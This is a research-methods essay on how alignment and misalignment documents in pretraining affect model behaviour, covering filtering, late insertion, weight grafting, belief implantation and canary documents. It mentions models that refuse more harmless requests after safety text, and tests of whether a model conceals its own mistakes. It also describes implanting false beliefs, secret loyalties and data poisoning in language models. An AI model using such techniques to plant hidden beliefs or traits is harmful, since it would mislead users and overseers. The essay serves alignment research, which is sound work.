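A pretraining experiment is worth its cost only if pretraining does something that a later, cheaper stage cannot. The commenter who raised how close the documents were to the questions also asked whether the lasting effect came from the order of the data or from its content. They proposed training the ordinary pretrained model on exactly the same alignment documents after pretraining, then putting it through the same post-training and later fine-tuning. They leaned towards content and gave about even odds that the effect would persist as well as it had in the original arm.

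The researchers agreed that the comparison was worth running and gave two reasons to insert the documents early anyway. First, further fine-tuning often degrades abilities, so developers may want to reserve the last steps of training for capabilities. Second, post-training that starts from a well-behaved base model may be less likely to reinforce a persona that only pretends to be aligned. A developer might prefer early insertion for these reasons, but they are not evidence that it produces a different model.

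The final version of the study includes an arm close to the one requested, but with about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. After post-training, that arm's model chose the misaligned action on 15% of the Article questions, compared with 13% for the model that had the documents throughout. The commenter's guess therefore looks right so far for alignment documents. The misalignment arms are evidence against it, since the models that received those documents late ended above the baseline and the one that received them throughout ended below it. If a second seed confirms that result, the timing of the documents can reverse the direction of their effect.

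### Filtering as an experimental arm

Planted documents test the effect of adding text to a corpus, while the filtered arm comes closer to testing the original worry that text already on the web makes models less aligned. Nobody wrote documents for the filtered arm, so overlap with the test questions is not a problem. Filtering also had a larger effect on the base model on the Textbook questions (18 points) than on the Article questions (14 points).

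The filter changed several things at once. It removed neutral and favourable text about AI as well as hostile text, so the result does not establish that negative depictions were responsible. It also removed much text that was not about AI, because the researchers chose to catch too much rather than too little. "Transformers" was among the most common terms that triggered the filter. One of the flagged documents they print is a podcast transcript, mostly an advertisement for a free networking course, in which a guest remarks that humans would be in "genocidal conflict" with any other equally intelligent species. The filtered model was also trained on 46.5 billion tokens of repeated text.

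The repeats are the least worrying of these changes. The filtered model averaged 48% across seven ability benchmarks and the unfiltered one 49%, so repetition did no visible harm. There is also no obvious reason why it would change choices about deception. A control with a random 9% of documents removed and replaced by repeats would have settled the question, but the study didn't include one.

A measurement problem could account for part of the gap as well. Of all the base models, the unfiltered one most favoured an answer for its position. Answers chosen by position come out 50% misaligned once both orders are averaged, which pulls a low score upwards. If a fraction g of a model's answers depends only on position and the rest are misaligned at a rate m, then

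score = 50g + (1 − g)m

For most prompts, the models picked the first option between 40% and 60% of the time. A model that picks it 60% of the time has g = 0.2, meaning that position determines 20% of its answers. It picks the first option in all of those and in half of the rest (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6). If its true rate were 31%, it would score 50 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 31, or about 35%. Position bias of that size would explain about 4 of the 14 points between the filtered and unfiltered models, leaving about 10 that it would not explain.

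It is less clear what the filtered model learned in place of the missing text. On questions about narcissism and similar traits, it scored worse than the unfiltered model and closer to chance, which the researchers attributed to a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave. On the alignment questions it moved away from chance, so it was not simply guessing. It may have been answering as a decent person would, with few ideas about how AIs differ from people. If so, the filter's benefit would shrink once post-training taught the model that it was an AI, and most of it did disappear at that stage.

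The early version of the study also combined the documents with the filter in its alignment arm, so the drop from 41% to 4% could not be attributed to either one alone. Readers on the forum asked for an arm with the documents alone, and the final version includes one. The documents lowered the rate to 9% without the filter and to 4% with it, and this difference largely disappeared after post-training.

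Filtering is therefore more useful as an experimental arm than as advice to developers. Another forum commenter argued that a model with no knowledge of reward hacking might generalise worse if it later discovered the behaviour during reinforcement learning, because it would lack the context to interpret it. The researchers replied that they did not expect to recommend filtering, partly because it would make models worse at reasoning about AI risk. Kyle O'Brien, a co-author, has since said that filtering helped modestly and that adding positive documents helped far more.

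### How to match the arms

An experimenter can remove most of these doubts before training starts. The following procedure assumes synthetic documents at 1% of the corpus.

1. **Fix the order.** Shuffle the ordinary corpus once, save the order, and reserve 1% of the positions at random. In every other position, all arms have the same text. All arms also start from the same initial weights, and no arm inherits a checkpoint. With a batch of 4.2 million tokens split into sequences of 2,048, as in the pretraining runs of Tice and colleagues, the reserved positions come to about 20 of the 2,048 sequences in each batch.

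2. **Replace text, don't add it.** The documents take the place of ordinary text in the reserved positions. Adding 5 billion tokens to a 500-billion-token run lengthens it by about 1,200 steps. That also stretches the learning-rate schedule, so every ordinary document arrives at a slightly different rate from its counterpart in the control. The displaced text should not mention AI, so that natural discussion of AI stays the same in every arm. Adding is the better choice only when the question is what a developer would gain by extending a finished corpus, and then the control needs an equal amount of other new text.

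3. **Match tokens and documents.** The aligned, misaligned and neutral sets should have the same total length, about the same number of documents, the same mix of genres and the same generating models. They should also match in tone, so that one set does not condemn what it describes while the other approves.

4. **Mask the loss where the control must learn nothing.** During training, the loss measures how badly the model predicted each token, and the updates to the weights reduce it. If the experimenter sets the loss on a planted document to zero, the model processes the document without learning to predict it. A control built this way keeps every other document in the same batch and at the same learning rate as in the treated arm.

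5. **Hold out whole topics.** Divide the topics before anyone writes a document. The Article and Textbook questions carry topic labels, so documents could cover, say, deception and sycophancy while the test covers shutdown and the acquisition of resources. A different model should write the held-out questions, and the wording of the options should give no clue to which is aligned.

Masking can go wrong in two ways. First, training sequences usually contain several documents packed together, and a model predicting the later ones can draw on the earlier ones. Unless the experimenter blocks attention across document boundaries, the control will still learn to use the planted text as context. Second, if the training code divides each batch's loss by the number of unmasked tokens, the remaining text counts for about 1% more in the control than in the treated arm. Dividing by the total number of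 tokens in both arms prevents this.

A masked control compares the documents with nothing, while a control with neutral documents compares them with other synthetic text. An experimenter who can run only one should choose the neutral documents, because they control for writing style and keep the amount of learned text equal.

In a filtered arm, fresh documents can replace the flagged ones if the source collection is larger than the run, so no text has to repeat. The matching control removes an equal amount of unflagged text of similar kinds, such as science, software and military writing, and refills the gap in the same way. A second filtered arm that removes only hostile portrayals of AI and leaves neutral ones in place would show which kind of text matters. Keyword rules are probably too crude to separate the two, so this arm would need a trained classifier.

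### What carries over to frontier models

The study shows that documents making up 1% of a corpus can still change which action a model picks when they are scattered among hundreds of billions of tokens of ordinary text with its own conflicting accounts of AI. Fine-tuning experiments leave that question open. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* provides some support from outside the original group. It used the same questions to compare models midtrained on alignment documents, on misalignment documents and on neither, and the three ranked in the expected order. Because it reused the questions, this result supports the direction of the effect but adds no evidence about its breadth.

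The size of the effect does not carry over. One percent is a large share for a single message, and natural text about AI is unlikely to cover each scenario as densely as these documents, which number some 2,800 per scenario. The effect's size also depends on how good the rest of the training is. Tice and colleagues ran their questions on three open models of similar size that were trained without such added documents. After post-training, Llama 2 chose the misaligned action on 44% of the Article questions, Olmo 2 on 17% and Olmo 3 on 15%. The alignment-upsampled model's 13% is far below its own baseline of 35% but only slightly below Olmo 3's score. A developer with a stronger training recipe might therefore gain much less from the documents. GPT-5.2 scores under 1%, which leaves almost no room for improvement, so an experiment on a frontier model would need a harder test.

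Frontier post-training also includes long reinforcement learning, which the four models did not have. Geodesic Research, the British non-profit behind the study, now says that alignment pretraining is not a complete solution for models that go through production post-training, and that replications have already seen alignment degrade during reinforcement learning. The paper cites evidence that the influence of pretraining grows with model size and the amount of data, but O'Brien treats it as an open question whether self-fulfilling misalignment is stronger or weaker in larger models.

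The study gives frontier developers a good reason to test alignment documents on their own models. It gives them a much weaker reason to remove discussion of AI risk from the corpus, because most of the filter's benefit was gone after post-training and adding misalignment documents did not reliably make the models worse.

Geodesic Research has moved away from full pretraining runs because midtraining produced enough of the effect, frontier laboratories told it that midtraining changes are easier for them to adopt, and it can now work with much larger open models. It mostly uses one with 120 billion parameters, about 17 times the size of the models in the original study.

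## Adding documents late as a stand-in for pretraining

The usual proxy for adding documents throughout pretraining is to take a model that someone else has pretrained and add the documents late in training. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 GPU-hours for each full run of 550 billion tokens. At that rate, repeating only the 50-billion-token midtraining stage would take about 1,800 GPU-hours, and continued pretraining on a billion tokens would take about 36. An experimenter can use the saved compute for more seeds, more controls or a much larger model. The proxy is useful only if documents added late change the model in roughly the same way as documents spread through pretraining.

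### Running the late stage

Late-insertion experiments differ mainly in where they start and how densely they pack the documents:

| | Starting checkpoint | Synthetic tokens | Share of the added stage | Post-training afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues, midtraining | Before midtraining | 500 million | 1% | Yes |
| Tice and colleagues, continued pretraining | After midtraining | 500 million | 50% | Yes |
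| Slocum and colleagues | Finished chat model | 20 million | Half of the documents | No |

A checkpoint saved just before midtraining is the best starting point, because the documents then join a stage the model would have gone through anyway. A finished base model is second best because it needs an extra stage. The control should go through that stage too, with neutral documents in place of the studied ones. Tice and colleagues instead compared their continued-pretraining models with a baseline that had stopped a billion tokens earlier. A finished chat model is the easiest to obtain, but adding documents to it is the least like pretraining. The experimenter also needs the post-training data and code, so a fully open family such as Olmo is more suitable than one that releases only weights.

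By the end of midtraining the learning rate is close to zero, so continued pretraining has to raise it again. Raising it changes the model even when the new text is ordinary, which is another reason for a control on the same schedule. A document's effect also depends on when it appears in midtraining. If the rate falls in a straight line from η to zero, documents spread evenly across the stage are trained at an average rate of η/2, while documents confined to the last tenth are trained at an average of η/20. Each document in the last tenth therefore moves the weights roughly a tenth as far, although less text follows to overwrite it. An experimenter imitating a particular developer should copy that developer's schedule. Otherwise, a pilot at three or four rates can find the highest one that doesn't noticeably worsen the model's prediction of ordinary web text. The pilot should use documents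 on an unrelated subject, so that nobody picks the rate that gives the most interesting result.

Replay data limits forgetting and keeps the documents from dominating everything the model writes. Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model from Meta. Without replay, the model sometimes brought up the implanted subject in answer to distantly related questions. Adding one ordinary web document for every synthetic one made this less common. In a smaller model, using fewer synthetic documents and more web text reduced these mentions further without weakening belief in the implanted facts, but it took much more compute. Keeping the planted documents to a realistic share of the training data also takes a lot of compute, because at 1%, every planted token requires 99 ordinary ones.

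They also began each document with a short tag and excluded the tag from the loss. The model learned the content but tended to produce it only after the tag, which reduced stray mentions even more and had little effect on belief. Tagging is a doubtful choice for imitating pretraining, because natural documents about AI have no tag, and the study is meant to test whether such documents influence an assistant when no tag is present.

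The documents should be varied. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. More variety made little difference when they asked the model about the implanted fact directly, but it greatly improved how well the model applied the fact elsewhere. Belief usually appeared once the model had trained on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as using a larger one. For one implausible claim, training for the same number of steps on 2,000 documents instead of 40,000 cut belief from 80% to 50%.

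Realism mattered much less than consistency and direct statement. It made no difference whether the documents attributed their claims to well-known institutions, invented ones or nobody. This weakens the suggestion, from Berglund and colleagues' experiment with two invented news sources, that the apparent source of planted documents should matter. The results are still compatible, because the models in that experiment could learn from their training data which source was usually right, while the documents about false facts gave no institution a better record than any other.

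Finally, every arm should go through post-training after the documents. If the documents are added to a finished assistant, the model has already learned how to behave, and no later training tests what the documents taught it. Many studies skip this step because it takes more work and often more compute than inserting the documents. The supervised fine-tuning that Tice and colleagues used covers about 4 billion tokens, four times as many as their continued-pretraining stage. Putting the documents before post-training is more realistic and is feasible on large models, since *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, on documents before chat fine-tuning. A commenter on Apollo Research's *practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* reported that a model from a fuller pipeline acted on the documents and kept the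 abilities of a baseline without them. The commenter added that the pipeline took more effort and compute than LoRA and slowed down each round of experiments.

### Grafting the change onto a chat model

Grafting avoids the cost of repeating post-training. The experimenter trains the base model on the documents, records how much each weight changed, and adds those changes to the public chat model made from the same base. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) defines the method formally. Let θ_base and θ_chat be the two sets of published weights, and let Δ be the change that minimises the prediction loss on the synthetic documents when added to θ_base. Then:

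θ_graft = θ_chat + Δ

The more common method also adds a change to θ_chat, but finds that change by training the chat model itself. *Shadow-FT* (2025) reports that fine-tuning chat models directly brought only marginal improvements and sometimes made them worse. It proposes tuning the paired base model instead and transferring the update to the chat model, because the two models have very similar weights, with a relative difference below 0.02.

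The small difference in weights gives only limited support for assuming that Δ has the same effect at both points. That 2% includes everything that separates an assistant from its base model, so a small difference in weights can produce a large difference in behaviour.

A more basic problem is that post-training never acts on what the documents taught. Write P(θ) for the weights that post-training produces from starting weights θ. Training on the documents and then repeating post-training gives P(θ_base + Δ). Grafting gives P(θ_base) + Δ. For a small Δ, calculus relates the two:

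P(θ_base + Δ) ≈ P(θ_base) + JΔ

J is the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in the starting weights affects the final ones. Grafting assumes that J is the identity matrix, so that post-training leaves the change intact. The graft overstates the documents' effect if post-training shrinks the change by pushing all models towards the same behaviour, and understates it if post-training builds on the documents. Tice and colleagues also saw the effect of misalignment documents reverse after post-training, which a graft could not have revealed.

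Grafting is therefore unsuitable for measuring persistence and better suited to screening, such as choosing which two of twenty document sets to put through a full pipeline. A second graft made from neutral documents would show how much of any change comes from the procedure. At least one comparison with full post-training, in a small model from the same family, would show whether grafting ranks the document sets correctly.

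### Signs that the added stage has damaged the model

A late training stage can change much more than the experimenter intended. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examined "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as a secret loyalty, to study it. Most still did well on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. But they followed instructions less reliably, predicted web text less accurately and showed less consistent preferences between outcomes than the models they came from.

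The outputs showed further problems. One model's rate of properly formatted reasoning fell from 100% to 56%. Several models had trained on documents about a fictional AI system called PRISM-4, and 15.2% of 18,584 completions from such models mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer. Arcadia Alignment judged 41% of a sample of these mentions to be complete non sequiturs, which is about 6% of all the completions. One model, given only the words "Imagine a world", began to discuss PRISM-4's opaque answers.

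Some of this evidence is disputed. A developer of those models replied that the team had trained them without reasoning and in a new chat format, which probably explains the broken reasoning. Another commenter argued that predicting web text poorly isn't clearly a fault in a chat model, and that we should expect a model trained to be poetic to follow precise instructions less well. The commenter thought the models were not broken but had quirks that were too prominent. The leaked names support at least the claim about quirks.

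Documents added late in training can be so prominent in a model that they spoil a test of whether it follows descriptions of AI. A model that recites the documents whenever AI comes up will score highly on questions about AI conduct, even if the documents don't affect what it does elsewhere. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a similar problem in models' internal activity. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes this activity even on the first few tokens of random text, and the change reveals the subject. An automated investigator with access to these changes was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than investigators that could only ask the model questions. The traces would probably be fainter in a model trained on the same documents among trillions of tokens of other text.

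Experimenters should therefore include prompts unrelated to AI in the damage checks and count how often each arm mentions names or phrases from its documents. They should also compare the arms on instruction-following, refusal of harmless requests and prediction of web text. If the neutral-document arm declines as much as the treated arm, the procedure caused the decline. If only the treated arm declines, its score on the main question may reflect the damage.

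### Testing how deeply the model holds what it read

Even an undamaged model may only be repeating its documents. Slocum and colleagues developed tests for this with 24 false claims that ranged from plausible news to nonsense. One set of documents stated that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model that had absorbed the claim should use it without being asked about it. The researchers had the model write code for a smart oven, asked it about safety procedures in commercial kitchens, and had it estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.

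Other tests challenged the belief. The researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Beliefs from synthetic documents mostly survived, except for the most implausible ones. For comparison, the researchers told an ordinary model to pretend that a claim was true. It answered direct questions as instructed but gave up the claim much more readily when told to scrutinise its reasoning. An experimenter can use the same comparison to check whether a trained model is only pretending.

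The last group of tests examined the model's internal activity, and it bears most directly on whether late insertion resembles pretraining. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in an 8-billion-parameter model and added 20 more that they did not train it on. They trained simple classifiers to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested them on the remaining one. The classifiers caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but they missed all the false claims about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five conceivable but false claims about earlier events. Catching a falsehood this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, since the classifiers may have picked up quirks of the documents, which used more words expressing surprise than web text does.

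Late documents thus seem to imitate pretraining best when little else in the model's knowledge contradicts them. Descriptions of AI behaviour are probably an intermediate case, because a web corpus contains text that supports and text that contradicts almost any claim about how AI systems act. Slocum and colleagues tested isolated facts and note that results may differ for values. Similar tests for behaviour would be easy to write. If the documents state that AI systems report their own mistakes, the experimenter could ask the model to design an incident procedure for a company that uses AI agents, and check whether the procedure relies on the agents' own reports. A separate task could give the model a mistake of its own to report or conceal.

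### Comparing early and late insertion

None of these checks shows whether results from adding documents in a late stage predict the results of a pretraining run. Testing this requires experiments that change only when the documents are added, and the few that exist have produced conflicting results.

In the base models of Tice and colleagues, alignment documents lowered misalignment more when they were added at the end, and misalignment documents raised it more. After post-training, the continued-pretraining model ended 2 points behind the one with alignment documents throughout, a gap well within the likely noise with one run of each.

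The model with documents throughout also received the same 500 million synthetic tokens during midtraining, so the comparison measures what 5 billion earlier tokens add to the late ones, which seems to be very little. The early documents might still have been effective alone, but no arm received documents only before midtraining.

Minder and colleagues matched the amount of text much more carefully. In their early arm, ordinary documents contain the assistant's comments throughout training, and the model learns from both. In the late arm, the model first learns from the same documents without comments. Midtraining then repeats the documents with the comments added, but only the comments count towards the loss, and the documents serve as context. Both models therefore learn from each document once and from each comment once.

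In the moral dilemmas, the larger early model beat the late one by 19 points, and the late model did no better than a model without comments. The early model also scored 14 points higher on the harder questions about the constitution, the statement of values from which a generator had written the comments. It ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the late model and the baselines favoured learning and creativity. For resistance to jailbreaks, late comments had worked at least as well as early ones. When Minder and colleagues later trained the models on chemistry text, all of them became less resistant to jailbreaks, but the early model kept its lead in the dilemmas.

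Besides timing, these arms differed in whether the model learned from the comments and documents together. In the early arm, it learns from each comment and its document at the same time, and the rest of the document follows the comment. In the late arm, it learns from the two separately. An ablation in the smaller model suggests that this could matter: when the researchers removed the loss on harmful documents but kept it on the comments, the model followed the constitution little better than one trained without comments. Some of the late arm's weakness may therefore come from masking the loss on the documents, which made it possible to match the arms. A second late arm with that loss restored would test this, although the model would learn from those documents twice.

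The early model's advantage in the dilemmas also depended on post-training. The standard recipe used 300,000 conversations in which a generator, following the constitution, had written the assistant's answers in the same voice as the comments. Minder and colleagues also trained models on the same prompts with their original answers. The early model's advantage appeared only with the matching answers. Using those answers instead of the originals gave the late model no extra benefit over the model without comments. With only ordinary post-training data, the researchers could have concluded that timing made no difference to these choices.

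Experiments with specialist text give some independent support for early exposure. One set mixed 300 million tokens of symbolic music into the pretraining of 1-billion-parameter models, then fine-tuned them on the same music. These models predicted unseen music better than models trained on it only in fine-tuning, and replay during fine-tuning did not close the gap. The improvement was only about 2% of the loss, and it was smaller for chemistry and mathematical proofs. With only 30 million tokens of music, a long pretraining run repeated the material so often that the model overfitted, and introducing it in the last tenth of the run worked better. A small document set may cause the same problem. These experiments measured text prediction, though, which can improve without any change in how an assistant acts.

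### The last text before post-training

Late text can also have effects that a test right after fine-tuning misses. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a 1-billion-parameter model that had been pretrained on 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on 500 million more tokens from a different source, including web text, mathematics, writing about how AI should behave, and safety text made up of harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques. After the same supervised fine-tuning, all six refused harmful requests at similar rates.

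Preference training for general helpfulness then reduced these refusals. The copy that had finished on web text lost 32.2 points and the copy that had finished on safety text lost 24.0. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task widened the gap, with losses of 16.9 and 6.1 points respectively. The results are averaged over three seeds, but the seeds apply to post-training and evaluation, so they don't measure how much the result would change if someone repeated the 500-million-token stage.

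Lu and colleagues also tested the effect of order by training two copies of a model on the same safety text and web text in opposite orders. On one set of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell 2.6 points for the copy trained on the safety text last and 12.7 points for the copy trained on it first. This does not contradict the advantage of early comments, because both copies were trained on the safety text within the last billion tokens before fine-tuning, so the comparison does not test exposure from the start of training.

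The result has limited relevance to description-following because writing about how AI should behave gave almost no overall protection, even though it contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text. The benefit came from text with worked cases close to the behaviour under test. That text also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

The protection was weaker the longer the model had already trained. The same 500 million tokens preserved 9.1 points of refusal after 49 billion tokens of pretraining, about 3 after 504 billion and 0.5 after 4 trillion. At the 49-billion-token checkpoint, cutting the safety text to 5 million tokens also removed most of the effect. However, Slocum and colleagues implanted facts with 20 million tokens in a model that had trained on trillions, so dose cannot always be measured as a share of prior training. Changing how a model responds to later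 training may take much more text than teaching it a claim.

### When a late proxy overstates or understates the effect

The disagreement between Tice and colleagues and Minder and colleagues may come partly from their different tests. The Article questions closely resemble the synthetic documents, and a model can learn to answer such questions from a small amount of recent text. The moral dilemmas are less like the training comments, so they may depend on values that the model has connected to many subjects over a long training run. Tice and colleagues also did not try to match their post-training to their documents, which could have hidden a benefit of early training like the one that appeared only with matching answers. Scale may also matter, since early comments helped the larger of the two models more. Putting Tice and colleagues' models through matched post-training and testing them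 on the dilemmas would help separate these explanations.

Until then, a late proxy is most likely to overstate an effect when the test resembles the documents and comes immediately after them. The documents are then recent, dense and uncontradicted, and the base models of Tice and colleagues show the result. Grafting or skipping post-training exaggerates the effect further when post-training would have weakened it. An experiment on a lightly trained checkpoint may also exaggerate how much a late stage protects against later erosion.

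Adding documents late is more likely to understate the effect of pretraining on them when the outcome is a broad tendency in unfamiliar situations, especially if post-training will reinforce the same character. Someone who had run only the late arm of Minder and colleagues' experiment would have concluded that the comments had no effect on the dilemmas. For misalignment documents, adding them late may even give the wrong direction of effect, if the reversal Tice and colleagues saw replicates with a second seed.

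Multiplying late results by a fixed factor cannot correct these errors. On the Article questions, including documents throughout training lowered the post-trained misalignment rate by about 22 points, and adding them in continued pretraining lowered it by about 20, a ratio of 1.1. In the moral dilemmas, early comments improved the score by about 18 points, but late comments changed it by about −1, so scaling up the late result would not have predicted the early one.

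A better check is to test both early and late insertion in a small model, using the outcome and post-training planned for the large one. Four arms are enough: no documents, early documents only, late documents only, and both. The two arms without early documents can share one pretraining run, and the two with early documents can share another, so the design needs two pretraining runs and four midtraining stages. Based on the compute Tice and colleagues used, that would take about 44,000 GPU-hours before post-training, compared with 80,000 for four separate runs. If late insertion reproduces most of the effect of early insertion, there are some grounds for using it alone in the larger model. If it doesn't, a larger late-insertion experiment would mostly measure the effect of recent text.

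## Planting canary documents

The designs described so far need a separate model for each condition, but canary documents let an experimenter compare conditions within one model. These documents contain invented content, such as an account of an AI assistant that does not exist. If the trained model can accurately describe how that assistant behaves, it can only have learned this from the planted text. Because each invented assistant is scored separately, the experimenter can plant documents about some assistants, leave others out, and compare the two groups' scores.

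### Why the content has to be invented

Attribution is rarely this clean with natural text. Bordt and Pawelczyk found 1,000 passages that a partly trained model could complete word for word, removed every exact copy from the training data, and trained the model again. The new model still completed 74.4% of the passages. Many such passages are software licences and other boilerplate, which exist in numerous near-copies. A claim such as "AI systems flatter their users" is even harder to trace, since many people have made it in their own words.

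Names have associations, so inventing one isn't enough. A model that has never read about an assistant called Grimshaw may still guess that the assistant is gloomy. The experimenter has to check that the corpus doesn't already contain the material and that a model trained without the canary documents doesn't guess the trait.

Several memorisation studies have made similar checks. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) searched 8.3 tebibytes of training data for overlaps of 40 words or more and dropped 156 candidate documents. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) describes a screen that uses a second model, trained only on the ordinary corpus, to discard excerpts that a model could reproduce without being trained on them. For invented assistants, searching for the assistant's name is easier than either method.

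The word "canary" has two other uses in this field. Benchmark authors put a canary string, a unique random identifier, into their files so that developers can find and remove those files from training data. Canary documents, by contrast, are meant to be trained on. Privacy researchers, including Bordt and Pawelczyk, also call a few odd tokens appended to a training text a canary, and use them to test whether a model has memorised that text. These tokens measure exact recall, not whether a model acts on a description. Researchers who publish their canary documents should include a canary string in them, so that later developers can remove them and future models don't learn the invented names.

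### Ten experiments in one training run

One training run can serve several experiments if the planted documents take up little of the corpus. Bordt and Pawelczyk fit ten experiments into 1.8% of a run's tokens. They retrained OLMo 2 1B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, using the same initial weights as the original run and keeping the other text in the same order. The original run served as the control. The retraining took 15 days on eight H100 GPUs, or 2,880 GPU-hours.

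Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies of benchmark contamination, memorisation, poisoned data and forgetting, and all five supported the original conclusions. In the contamination experiment, four copies of a benchmark question and its answer raised accuracy on such questions by about 1 point, and 144 copies raised it by 19. These gains are smaller than those in the original study, which Bordt and Pawelczyk did not set out to match. The replications therefore show that the effects still occur when experiments share a training run, but not that they stay the same size.

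The planted material barely changed the model's general ability. On 10,000 benchmark questions not used in any of the experiments, the model scored 55.15%, compared with 55.51% for the control. The sampling error of each score is about 0.5 points.

In one of the new experiments, Bordt and Pawelczyk made canary documents by having a language model paraphrase four texts about fictional subjects, including one about a government of Mars, 10,000 times each. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the probability that the model being trained gave to the right answers about these subjects. It then raised or lowered the number of paraphrases in the next stretch of training so that this probability would follow a rising target. By the end, the model had trained on 26 million tokens of paraphrases, about 6.5 million per subject, and answered 25% of the questions correctly. This indicates roughly how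 much text a small model may need, but it can't give a dose-response curve, because the program chose each dose based on what the model had already learned.

The requirement that the experiments don't influence each other has an exact form. Write Y_i(S) for the outcome of experiment i in a run that contains the set of experiments S. Bordt and Pawelczyk call the experiments independent if, for every experiment i and every set T of other experiments,

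Y_i({i}) has the same distribution as Y_i({i} ∪ T)

If adding other experiments to the run doesn't change the outcome of any one experiment, then the difference in each experiment's outcome between the run with all ten and the run with none estimates the effect of that experiment alone.

Checking the condition directly would take a full run for every combination of experiments, and ten experiments have 1,024 combinations. Bordt and Pawelczyk replace this with a set of short runs from an existing checkpoint:

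1. Take a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining, with the optimiser's saved state.
2. Train it for 100 steps (about 210 million tokens) with one experiment's data in place of roughly 1% of the text. This is much denser than in the real run, so that any interaction has a chance to appear.
3. Measure the outcomes of all the experiments, including those whose data the model has not just seen, and subtract the outcomes without any planted data. The results form one row of a table.
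4. Repeat this for each experiment. The diagonal of the table then holds each experiment's effect on its own outcome, and the other cells hold its effects on the rest.
5. Add a row for a run with the data of all the experiments at once.
6. Measure the noise by training for 2,000 steps with no planted data and scoring every outcome at intervals of 100 steps. A cell counts as a dependence only if it lies further from zero than the gap between the highest and lowest of these scores.

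If the experiments are independent, the off-diagonal cells stay within the noise and the last row resembles the diagonal. Bordt and Pawelczyk first tried the method on ten benchmarks that they expected to overlap. Training on the answers to the ARC-Easy science questions raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points, so the test can detect a dependence. They found none among their own experiments, either with a later checkpoint or with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

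The test could not cover the experiment with the removed passages, because that experiment depends on text being absent for the whole run. It would also miss any interaction that takes more than 100 steps to build up. A table that shows no interference is therefore good evidence against strong, direct effects and weaker evidence against slower ones.

### Random doses in Hubble and Apertus

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, with and without planted texts. The planted texts included many book passages, synthetic biographies, chats and benchmark questions. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer texts at the higher counts. The copies totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger.

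Their method of inserting text is worth copying. They picked a training sequence at random and inserted the planted text between two of its documents, with the usual end-of-document markers. They then trimmed the sequence to its original length without cutting the planted text, and put at most one planted text in any sequence. They also removed 7,540 ordinary documents that matched the planted material, so that a text meant to appear four times did appear four times.

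The same number of copies left weaker memories in the models trained on the larger corpus, so the number of copies alone does not determine how strongly a text is memorised. Wei and colleagues also tested timing in six further runs, planting the texts in only one half or one quarter of training. Texts confined to the first quarter left no memory in the final model, while texts confined to the last quarter left stronger memories than texts spread evenly through training.

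To check for interference, they trained three models with only one group of planted texts each (copyright, privacy or benchmarks). Each matched the combined model on its own group. There were signs of interference within a group, however. Models that had trained on some questions from WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, did worse on the WinoGrande questions left out of their training data than models with no planted text. Interference seems more likely when the planted texts resemble each other, as descriptions of invented assistants would.

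Their results also show that the choice of test matters. The models memorised chats under invented usernames, but when given a username, they were close to chance at picking that user's persona from ten options. When given the persona instead, the 8-billion-parameter model picked the right username 34% of the time for chats with 64 copies, against 10% by chance. An experimenter who ran only the first test would have concluded that the model had learned nothing about the users.

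*Apertus* (2025) describes planted text in a much longer run. Its developers trained a family of open models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. They included excerpts from Project Gutenberg, an archive of out-of-copyright books, to measure word-for-word memorisation, and some synthetic documents for research on data poisoning. The memorisation probes follow a design from *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), in which groups of 500 book excerpts appear between 1 and 128 times.

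For the 70B model, the data for the first 9 trillion training tokens included one set of excerpts and the poisoned documents, about 2 billion tokens together. The data for the next 3 trillion included a smaller set. The last 3 trillion had no planted text, so any trace in the finished model survived at least 3 trillion tokens of later training.

This run used Goldfish loss, which excluded about 0.3 trillion tokens from the training loss to make it harder for the model to learn text word for word. Weak memorisation of the excerpts could therefore be due to Goldfish loss rather than too few copies. The run also may not have used all the data prepared for each stage, so the model may have seen a different number of copies than planned. Anyone who plants documents in a large run should ask for a log of the training data the model actually received.

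### A design for description-following

Hubble and Apertus measure what models remember. Measuring whether models act on descriptions requires a different kind of document, but the doses can be randomized in the same way. The following design extends the 2023 invented-chatbot experiment to pretraining.

The experimenter invents 120 assistants, each with a made-up name and one arbitrary trait. One might always give distances in nautical miles, another might end each reply with a proverb, and another might write every year in Roman numerals. The traits should be easy for a small model to produce, since in the 2023 experiment even the largest model never managed to answer in German. A random draw then gives each assistant a dose:

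| Documents per assistant | Assistants | Documents in total | Tokens at 500 per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 0.1 million |
| 30 | 20 | 600 | 0.3 million |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 1 million |
| 300 | 20 | 6,000 | 3 million |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 | 10 million |
| Total | 120 | 28,800 | 14.4 million |

In a run of 210 billion tokens, these documents make up about 0.007%. Over 100,000 steps, they average 144 of the 2.1 million tokens in each batch.

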